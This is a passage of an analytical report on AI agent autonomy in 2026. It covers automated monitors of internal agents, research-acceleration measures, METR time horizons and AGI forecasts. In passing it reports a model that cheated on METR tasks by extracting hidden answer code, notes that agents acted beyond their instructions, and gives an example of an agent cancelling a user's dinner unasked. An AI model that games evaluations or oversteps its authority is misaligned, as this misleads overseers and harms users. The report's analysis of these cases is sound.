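Supervision at AL4 also doesn't mean that a person sees each decision. In August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The company analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month, or over 370 a second. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in the month. A separate system goes through the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of the most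 serious cases each week reach a person.

People at Anthropic therefore set the tasks and judge the results, while software does nearly all the checking in between. The low rate of blocked decisions may mean that the agents seldom attempt anything they shouldn't, or that the monitor misses some of what they attempt.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses different measures from Anthropic's index. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, its agents' total running time was less than its researchers' total working time.

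eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that 3.1 agent-workdays means 24.8 hours of agents running for each eight-hour day that a person works. Several agents can run at once, and the count includes subagents, which other agents start to hand over part of a job. The total counts running time regardless of results, so an agent that spends all night on an approach that fails adds as much as one that runs equally long and solves the problem.

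OpenAI also announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September. It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its target for a full automated researcher is March 2028. The agents still need a good deal of steering. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

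OpenAI sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. Every category grew between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a very small share of the total.

That last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI counted tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A recommendation to abandon a project may take one sentence, while the code for an experiment can run to thousands of lines, so an agent could influence plans heavily without producing much planning text. But OpenAI also states directly that people set its research priorities, choose which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system.

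Agents now make smaller decisions that people used to make. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. Researchers seem to be asking agents what went wrong instead of their colleagues.

### Choosing the next step

Between setting a research priority and writing code, a researcher makes many choices about what to try next. Anthropic tested whether Claude could make these choices as well as its staff could.

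The company's researchers studied real sessions from January to March 2026 in which a colleague and Claude investigated an open-ended problem, such as a model's poor test score. They picked out 129 moments when the person had taken a detour before getting back on track, showed various Claude models the work up to that moment, and asked each what it would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's or the person's next step was better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview, its best model in April 2026, beat it 64% of the time.

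Anthropic acknowledges that it deliberately chose moments when the person had gone wrong. Almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of winning, so a score of 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Claude might do much worse at the moments when they chose well.

The improvement between models is more informative, because both faced the same situations. But with 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points. The judge was also a Claude model, and it may prefer how newer Claude models reason.

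Anthropic has also let agents run an entire research project, on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The company measured success as the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents came up with the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

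People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so the project fits the middle reading of "independently". The scoring rules probably helped a lot, because they let the agents find out quickly whether an idea had worked, as a proof checker does in mathematics. Most research problems have no such score. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Anthropic itself says that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose the goal, in both engineering and research.

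### When companies grade themselves

All of these figures come from companies measuring their own work, and many come from AI systems rating AI systems. Claude rated the tasks in Anthropic's index, and an automated classifier decided which of OpenAI's agent sessions had succeeded. There are too many records for people to read, but a model may miss the same subtle errors as the model it is grading.

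Another weakness of Anthropic's index is its reliance on written records. If a researcher decides over lunch to drop a line of work, the records may contain only the resulting instruction. The result also depends on how the company divides the work into tasks and weights them. Counting a hundred small repairs as a hundred tasks would give a very different percentage from counting them as one.

A company could have reasons to bias such figures in either direction. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published its index, and investors may like the idea of AI that builds better AI, while regulators and worried members of the public would rather hear that people are in charge.

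Staff members' own estimates don't help much either. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent thought that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. By October, users of its most capable internal model estimated an average of about twelve times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, treated those later answers as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that people gave them with little effort in informal Slack polls, and that speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

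METR has good reason to distrust such answers. In a 2025 experiment, it randomly chose the tasks for which open-source programmers could use AI. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. AI models have improved enormously since then, but people may not have become better at estimating their own speed. In May, METR (2026) made a similar criticism of a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports, citing its small sample and the way it framed its questions. In July, METR (2026) added that reports of AI's contributions to research favour successes, which makes them hard to generalise from.

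### More code is not more research

Anthropic found that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May, Claude had written more than 80% of the company's new code. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much more research the extra code represents. He used a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

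Y = C^β × N^(1 − β)

Here Y is a researcher's total output, C is the amount of code and N is everything else the researcher produces, such as ideas and written analysis. The exponent β is the share of working time spent on code before AI. Kwa assumed that this share was half and, to be cautious, that AI helped only with code. An eightfold increase in C then multiplies Y by 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

This formula assumes that extra code is moderately useful even without extra ideas. Kwa also tried versions in which it is more useful or less useful, and the total gain stayed between about 2.7 and 3.1 times. If extra code were nearly useless without more ideas, sensible researchers would spend less time on it. An eightfold rise in code would then mean that AI had sped up coding enough to free much of their day for thinking. If extra code were very useful, they would spend more time on it, and a smaller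 gain per hour would explain the same rise. Kwa also allowed for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, which lowered the range to between 2.3 and 2.7. His central estimate is that a researcher's output rose about 2.5 times.

The calculation depends heavily on what a line of code is worth. In METR's 2025 experiment, programmers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task. If Anthropic's code now uses 1.8 times as many lines for the same work, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. Researchers may also be writing code they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as a tool that diagrams a project, and some may do this simply because they enjoy it. Kwa thinks these effects would have to be very large to bring the gain below 2. He says others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

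A commenter on a forum copy of Kwa's note raised a different objection. Their team can now test more product ideas, more cheaply, but finds good ones about as often as before. One person's experience proves little about Anthropic, but if the same is true there, human judgement about what to test still limits progress, however much code the agents write.

When AI speeds up researchers, the company's overall progress speeds up by less, because research also needs computing power. Kwa cites researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb that, if computing power stays the same, the overall speed-up is the researchers' speed-up raised to the power 0.55. A 2.83-fold speed-up for researchers then becomes a 1.77-fold speed-up overall. Kwa's figures are compatible with Anthropic's statement in April that AI's contribution was "well short of" doubling its pace of progress, because he was measuring researchers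 and Anthropic was measuring the whole company.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

How fast the models improve is a better test than how busy everyone is. METR measured this between 12 August and 29 October 2026 for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR access to test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and interviews with staff.

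METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On an index that combines many tests into one score, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR attributed about 80% of it to AI, according to Infobae, but considered that share very uncertain.

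Eighty per cent of an increase of 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would account for a speed-up of roughly 1.7 times. That is close to the 1.77 from Kwa's model, which started from code rather than test scores. The match may be partly luck, since both numbers have wide margins of error and cover different periods. But it makes both a gain of only a few per cent and the twelvefold gain that staff reported look unlikely.

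METR pointed out that its estimate may exaggerate progress on messier work, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check. It also said that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster by comparison.

Outsiders cannot easily check the estimate either. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying that the details were commercially sensitive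 and could help others speed up.

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models. It found that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration in AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Ajeya Cotra of METR drew a stronger conclusion from her colleagues' report than some others there did. She read it as showing that Anthropic had probably already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and remarks that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

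However, a company can double its pace while people make all the major choices, if AI does enough of the work that follows from them. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use AI mainly as an assistant and that contributions made entirely by AI are a smaller part of the work. METR saw some signs that such contributions would soon matter more. In McCandlish's summary of its view, AI working alone cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model.

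### Agents outside the AI companies

Anthropic also studied how its customers use agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and from the interface through which other companies connect their software to Claude.

In Claude Code, the median stretch of independent work lasted about 45 seconds before Claude finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The length exceeded by only one stretch in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in early October 2025 to over 45 minutes by early January 2026, then fell somewhat as many new users arrived.

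Anthropic thinks people give its agents less freedom than the agents could handle. It cites METR's estimate that Opus 4.5 could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that this figure is only roughly comparable to how long an agent runs, because it measures the time a person would need. An agent might finish five hours of human work in half an hour.

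People supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. By default, they have to approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong.

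That is a sensible way to supervise if people are watching. The interruption rate suggests that some of them are, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes they missed. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Claude also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. In 35% of its stops, it was offering the user a choice between approaches. These pauses return decisions to a person, although Claude may not always pause at the right moments and may ask some unnecessary questions.

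Anthropic looked at single actions, such as running a program or sending a message, in the data from other companies' software. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was lower for complex work (67%) than for very simple work (87%). People seem to supervise least closely where the agent has the most decisions to make, because approving several hundred steps in a long project is more tedious than approving a change to one line of code.

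Claude also scored the actions for autonomy from 1 to 10, with higher scores when the agent seemed to be working independently of explicit instructions. Automatic cryptocurrency trading averaged 7.7 and sending meeting reminders 7.6. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. It also could not see whether someone at the customer's company reviewed the work later, so some agents may have had more supervision than they appeared to.

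Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, and the study covers only one company's models. It is also getting old. In a June follow-up, Anthropic examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from around 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. People made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Anthropic's June report on the economic effects of AI (Anthropic, 2026) describes a wider shift from conversation towards long tasks that Claude carries out itself. A similar study today would probably find agents making more decisions between human instructions.

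### Agents that send email and spend money

OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse bring agents to people who have never written code. These agents can send email and buy things on a user's behalf. Their individual decisions are often trivial, such as which of two similar kettles to order, but they affect other people and can be awkward to reverse. A user can't take back an email that a colleague has read, whereas a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file.

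The 0.8% figure for irreversible actions is therefore a poor guide to these products. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action was sending an email to a customer. Such actions were rare in its sample partly because so much of it was programming, and they are bound to be more common among agents that handle people's correspondence and shopping.

How much a consumer agent decides depends on what its user allows. If the user asks to approve every purchase, the agent only makes suggestions. If the user tells it to spend up to £40 on a birthday present for her sister and have it delivered, the agent chooses the present, the shop and perhaps the message on the card. She may not see any of these choices until after the present has arrived.

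### Delegated decisions and unauthorised ones

In the birthday case, the user delegated the decision by setting a purpose and a limit and leaving the rest to the agent. Even if the agent chooses a bad present, it has done what she asked. Most of the decisions in Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures were delegated in the same way. When the training jobs crashed, for example, Claude chose which settings to test because an engineer had asked it to find the fault.

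An agent can also go beyond its instructions. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest train to Manchester on Friday, and the agent books one at six in the morning. She dislikes the time, but her request left that choice to the agent. If the agent also cancels her Thursday evening dinner so that she can get some sleep, it has made a decision she never gave it, even though it had access to her calendar.

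The boundary is not always clear, because every request leaves something unsaid. A person who asks an agent for a train ticket presumably also wants it to enter her name and pay the fare, but she might or might not want it to buy insurance. People settle such questions with a human assistant through shared habits and sometimes by arguing, while an agent has to infer the answer or ask.

During 2026 AI systems did act beyond their instructions, as OpenAI acknowledged in its September report and Fortune (2026) described in its coverage.

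The difference affects what a user can do about a bad decision. When an agent chooses badly within the freedom it was given, the user can write a narrower request or ask to approve the final choice. A narrower request is much less reliable when the agent has already ignored a limit, so the user needs controls that work whether or not the agent follows instructions, such as a bank card with a low spending limit or an account that cannot delete anything.

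An agent can also take an unauthorised action without being independent in the strong sense. The agent that cancels the dinner is still working on the journey its user asked for, though by unacceptable means. To be independent in the strong sense, it would have to choose the goal itself, for example by deciding that someone should go to Manchester.

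## What do trends and forecasts say about the next five years?

AI agents in 2026 can finish some projects that would take a person days, though people choose the projects and often have to step in. Much of the argument about the next five years is about how quickly these projects are getting longer. METR, the non-profit that studied Anthropic's research, tracks this with the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated success rate.

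### How METR measures a time horizon

According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR starts by timing professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whom it pays to do its tasks as fast as they can. For most tasks, it then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that limits the effect of one very slow attempt.

An AI model then attempts each task six times, with access to tools. Software scores the attempts, and reviewers look at any that might involve cheating. METR then fits an S-shaped logistic curve, which relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. On a logarithmic scale, going from one hour to two is the same size of step as going from eight to sixteen. The curve can be written like this:

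P = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^k)

P is the chance of success, and T is how long the task takes a person. k sets how sharply P falls as T increases. H is the 50% time horizon, the value of T at which P is one half.

To measure a model's horizon, H, METR wants tasks whose parts depend on one another, such as debugging a system in which each repair reveals another fault. A model can't reach a 1,000-hour horizon by solving a thousand one-hour maths problems, because a thousand people could each solve one. H also doesn't measure how long an agent can work alone.

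METR's task lengths are also based on people who are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need far less time.

METR put GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, at 2 hours 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely among tasks of about that length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running a model again therefore helps with only some of its failures.

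### The gap between 50% and 80%

Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the graph covers only software. Both points are fair. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), in which Thomas Kwa and his METR colleagues introduced the measure, found that 80% horizons were about one-fifth as long as 50% horizons.

The gap was about as wide for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

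A fivefold gap corresponds to a k of about 0.86. For a model with a 16-hour horizon, the formula then gives a 35% chance of success on a 32-hour task, a 95% horizon of about half an hour, and a 99% horizon of under five minutes. The last two figures only illustrate the shape of the curve. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

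The success rate that matters depends on how easily someone can check the work. A mathematician with a proof checker can make good use of a system that fails half the time, but someone whose agent writes to customers needs a more reliable one.

The tasks AI agents complete with 50% success are about five times longer than those they complete with 80% success, a gap of about 2.3 doublings. If both lengths keep growing at the same rate, it will take agents about nine months to reach 80% success on the tasks they now complete half the time if the lengths double every four months, or about sixteen months if they double every seven.

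### Where the measure stops working

The 50% horizon grew from four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024. By February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours (Timothy B. Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*).

The 95% confidence interval for that last estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and it was running out of them. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite had 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

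There are also few measurements of how long people take on the longest tasks. When METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, 31 of them were eight hours or longer, but it had timed people on only five of those, and the times for the rest were estimates.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much such errors matter. If the human times were wrong by as much as one person's speed typically differs from another's, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount doesn't change their growth rate. But METR may have assigned its strongest people to its hardest tasks, which would affect long tasks more than short ones. ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data.

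In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, William Fithian (2026) questions whether equal steps on the graph represent equal progress. He reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and o1, so some of the rapid growth in 2024 may reflect how similar those tasks are in difficulty more than how much the models improved.

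Cheating can also make a measurement unreliable. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

In November METR published new results that include longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential gains where software can check the answer and weaker results where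 the work needs judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Judgement is improving, though. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar".

### Sixty more months

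If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, its future length is

H(t) = H0 × 2^(months/d)

where H0 is the starting horizon and d is the number of months it takes to double. Starting from 16 hours in May 2026, 60 months leads to May 2031. With a doubling time of seven months, the horizon doubles 8.6 times and grows about 380-fold, to roughly 6,100 hours. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so this is three years of work. With a doubling time of four months, it doubles 15 times and grows 32,768-fold, to about 524,000 hours, or more than 260 years of work.

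METR's own estimates of the doubling time vary even more widely than that.

| Doubling time | Source | Horizon in May 2031 | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025 | 6,100 hours | 3 |
| 165 days | Models since 2023, old tasks | 34,000 hours | 17 |
| 131 days | Models since 2023, revised tasks | 250,000 hours | 125 |
| 4 months | Round figure for recent growth | 524,000 hours | 262 |
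| 89 days | Models since 2024, revised tasks | 24 million hours | 12,000 |

The second and third rows cover the same period of AI progress. METR changed some of its tasks and re-estimated a somewhat smaller group of models, which lowered its figures for GPT-4 and raised its figure for GPT-5. This made the trend steeper, so extending it over five years gives 125 working years instead of 17.

Errors in the starting point matter much less. If the true horizon in May 2026 was 7 hours instead of 16, later milestones would arrive only five to eight months late.

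Eric Schmidt's five-year period ends in May 2029, 36 months into the 60 covered here. If the length of project AI systems can complete doubles every seven months from two working days, it will reach about 570 hours, or 14 working weeks, by then. If it doubles every four months, it will reach about 8,200 hours, or four working years. The trend therefore supports a forecast of much longer projects over the next two or three years, but it leaves their length uncertain.

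The figures for 2031 may not describe a real quantity, because nobody can time one person on a 260-year task. Cotra points out that people divide long projects into parts, so a year of software work may be a collection of jobs lasting a few weeks each. If agents could reliably do 80-hour jobs and hand them over well, they might be able to complete projects of any size. She doubts this would fully work, because splitting a six-month project into parts that workers can do without knowing the whole might itself take two months. But if the argument is even partly right, the important threshold is a few weeks of work, and the time horizon will stop being informative long before it reaches centuries.

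The projected growth in the horizon also wouldn't show that agents had begun to set their own goals, because every task in METR's suite comes with a goal and a way to score the result. A longer horizon would let agents carry out much larger projects from a brief request, which is the middle reading of "independently".

### The same models on real work

Companies now publish success rates for tasks that their own staff give to agents. OpenAI reported in November that agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks that would take four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

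For a rough comparison with METR's figures, a logistic curve through each month's pair of figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. Agents were therefore far less capable on OpenAI's real work than on METR's tasks, but their horizon on that work was doubling about every five months. Each curve is fitted to only two points, so the doubling time could easily be a month or two longer or shorter.

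In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam focuses on the 80% horizon, the length of task that AI systems complete successfully 80% of the time. He estimates it at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools, and at about nine minutes at Google. The 80% horizons that forecasters extrapolate from METR's graph are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend.

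Part of this gap arises because METR bases its task lengths on how long the general programmers it pays take to finish them. Naam notes that an expert in a particular field may work up to ten times faster, so a three-hour task in METR's suite might take an OpenAI engineer about 20 minutes. That would still leave a gap of three or four times, probably because real work is messier than METR's tasks.

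The 50% horizon can grow quickly while the 80% horizon hardly moves if agents keep failing at some short tasks. OpenAI's breakdown by type of work suggests that agents do keep failing at some of them. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. A task's length is only part of what makes it hard for agents. Naam is right that METR's horizons greatly overstate what agents can reliably do in a real job, but his evidence for slow growth depends on the success rate he chose.

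### What the companies are aiming for

OpenAI has met its research-intern goal by its own definition and now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Indian Express, the company says it is "making strong progress" towards a system that can advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended).

In its best-known forecast, Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It defined this as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work through tasks lasting days or weeks. The 2026 results in mathematics make this look like a good forecast, but AI systems have done nothing comparable in most other disciplines, and the forecast period has only just begun.

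These dates show what the companies are spending money on, but they are weaker evidence of what will happen, because an ambitious date also helps a company attract investors and staff. Forecasters with no product to sell are a useful check on these dates.

### What independent forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations answer a new set of questions each month (Tetlock and Karger, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute also surveys superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events, and members of the public.

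The eighth wave of questions ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). To count as AGI, a commercially available system would have to beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert's central date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' central date was 2047.

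These dates are all conditional on AGI arriving this century. Multiplying the probability for each date by the probability that it does gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 20% chance by 2039. The typical expert would therefore give a much lower chance by 2031.

In an older survey, from late 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines, without help, would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast also gave 2047, as the year by which this had a 50% chance of happening. When they asked about the full automation of all occupations, the 50% date was 2116, even though an occupation is made up of tasks. That 69-year difference is a reason to distrust both dates. The survey also predates most of the progress in this report, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

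None of these AGI forecasts directly predicts whether AI systems will soon act independently, because an agent could run a laboratory for months without being better than most lawyers, accountants and architects at their jobs.

Another panel question comes closer to Yuval Noah Harari's corporation without human executives. In its fourth wave, in November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion. The median expert gave a 5% chance by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2032, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. People would still be in charge of such companies, but they could hardly check most of what their company did.

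### When a share of votes became a probability

The institute at first misreported the panel's most quoted result. In the panel's first wave, in 2025, the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would compress years of research into days or weeks and develop new cures for cancer by itself. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement, originally said that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario.

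The question asked what percentage of panel members would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The answers are therefore forecasts of vote share, not probabilities that each scenario will happen. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that she will win the election. Similarly, an expert who was sure that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario should have answered 23%, even if he was equally sure that the scenario wouldn't happen.

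After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected the report in December 2025. It now says that experts, on average, expect 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. A co-author defended the original approach, noting that forecasters sometimes substitute predictions about a group's later judgement for probabilities. If respondents treated the question that way, the 23% may be close to the probability they would give the rapid scenario, but nobody knows how many did.

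Critics also complained that the slow scenario assumed too much progress. In it, AI handled about half of all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots made coffee in some homes. Respondents who expected less had no lower option. The same author, who was not speaking officially for the institute, replied that the question asked for the best match, so someone who expected less progress could still choose "slow".

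As of December 2026, one part of the slow scenario already looks too pessimistic. In that scenario, AI systems in 2030 rarely produce new and workable solutions to difficult problems, but they produced several in mathematics this year. The scenario's prediction about household robots may still turn out to be too optimistic. Because one scenario can be too pessimistic in some parts and too optimistic in others, the panel's narrower questions are more useful for checking its judgement than its choice among the three scenarios.

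### How earlier forecasts have turned out

The panel's forecasts for particular tests have mostly been too low. In the fourth wave, the median expert predicted that the best AI score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. The jump was therefore smaller than it looks in percentages, but the score still reached the panel's 2030 forecast about five years early.

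In the eighth wave, experts forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. METR published its figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview before the survey closed. Stronger models have come out since, and Naam's comparison implies that forecasters now extrapolate an 80% horizon of nearly nine hours from general capability scores. If that is right, AI systems have far exceeded the forecast for 2026 and have already passed eight hours, which the median expert expected by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028. But no one has confirmed the extrapolation by running models on enough tasks of that length.

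Specialists have also been too cautious. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to make AI research only 1.15 to 1.3 times faster this year, while METR estimated that it about doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred. It forecast that the time horizon would grow at an ever-increasing rate. In the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), readers compared the scenario's forecasts with results that summer. The scenario projected an 80% time horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5, then the best model METR had measured, had a horizon of 25 minutes. It also projected that AI would score 85% on a standard programming test by the end of August, when the best score was about 75%.

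*AI 2027* seems to have been too optimistic about the time horizon, since Mythos Preview's three hours came in May 2026, at least five months later than in the scenario. Zvi considers METR's finding about Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario, which suggests that it was too cautious about the speed-up in research.

Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to correct for past errors. In January 2026, her median forecast for the year-end 50% horizon was 24 hours. By March, after seeing the results for Opus 4.6, she thought that was much too low and guessed over 100 hours. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the strongest available models can now do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If Todd is right, her January forecast is closer to what models can do now than her March guess.

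The panel also underestimated AI in mathematics. In the second wave, between 18 August and 15 September 2025, LEAP (2025) asked 277 experts whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem by various dates. These seven famous problems each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, and mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert put the chance at 60% by 2040, according to Tetlock and Karger, and at 20% by 2030, according to Victoria Bazir's article about the panel's results.

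The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven, and Levent Alpöge and Claude proved it fourteen months after the survey closed. One such event doesn't refute a 20% forecast, but it is stronger evidence alongside the panel's other misses, which were mostly in the same direction. The panel's median dates are probably too late for work that a computer can check. It's less clear that the same correction applies to its AGI forecast, which depends on progress in every kind of office work.

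The forecasting site Metaculus asked a stricter question about the same prizes. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires the AI system to be "operating independently" and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish the result. In mid-2026 the median answer was December 2035, though from only 17 forecasters. The Riemann proof clearly meets the panel's condition, since Claude did much of the technical work, but it wouldn't meet Metaculus's even if a journal published it, because Alpöge set the direction.

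## What could keep AI systems dependent on people?

Extending a trend to 2031 means assuming that it will continue unchanged. Sceptics have several reasons to expect that it won't, some about what AI systems can do and others about what people will let them do.

### Mistakes over a hundred steps

Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the job. It would finish a 100-step job about 37% of the time (0.99^100), and one of Eric Schmidt's "1,000-step recipes" about once in 23,000 attempts. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has used a version of this calculation to argue that language models inevitably drift into error, counting each fragment of text as a step.

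A little more accuracy at each step makes a large difference:

| Success per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
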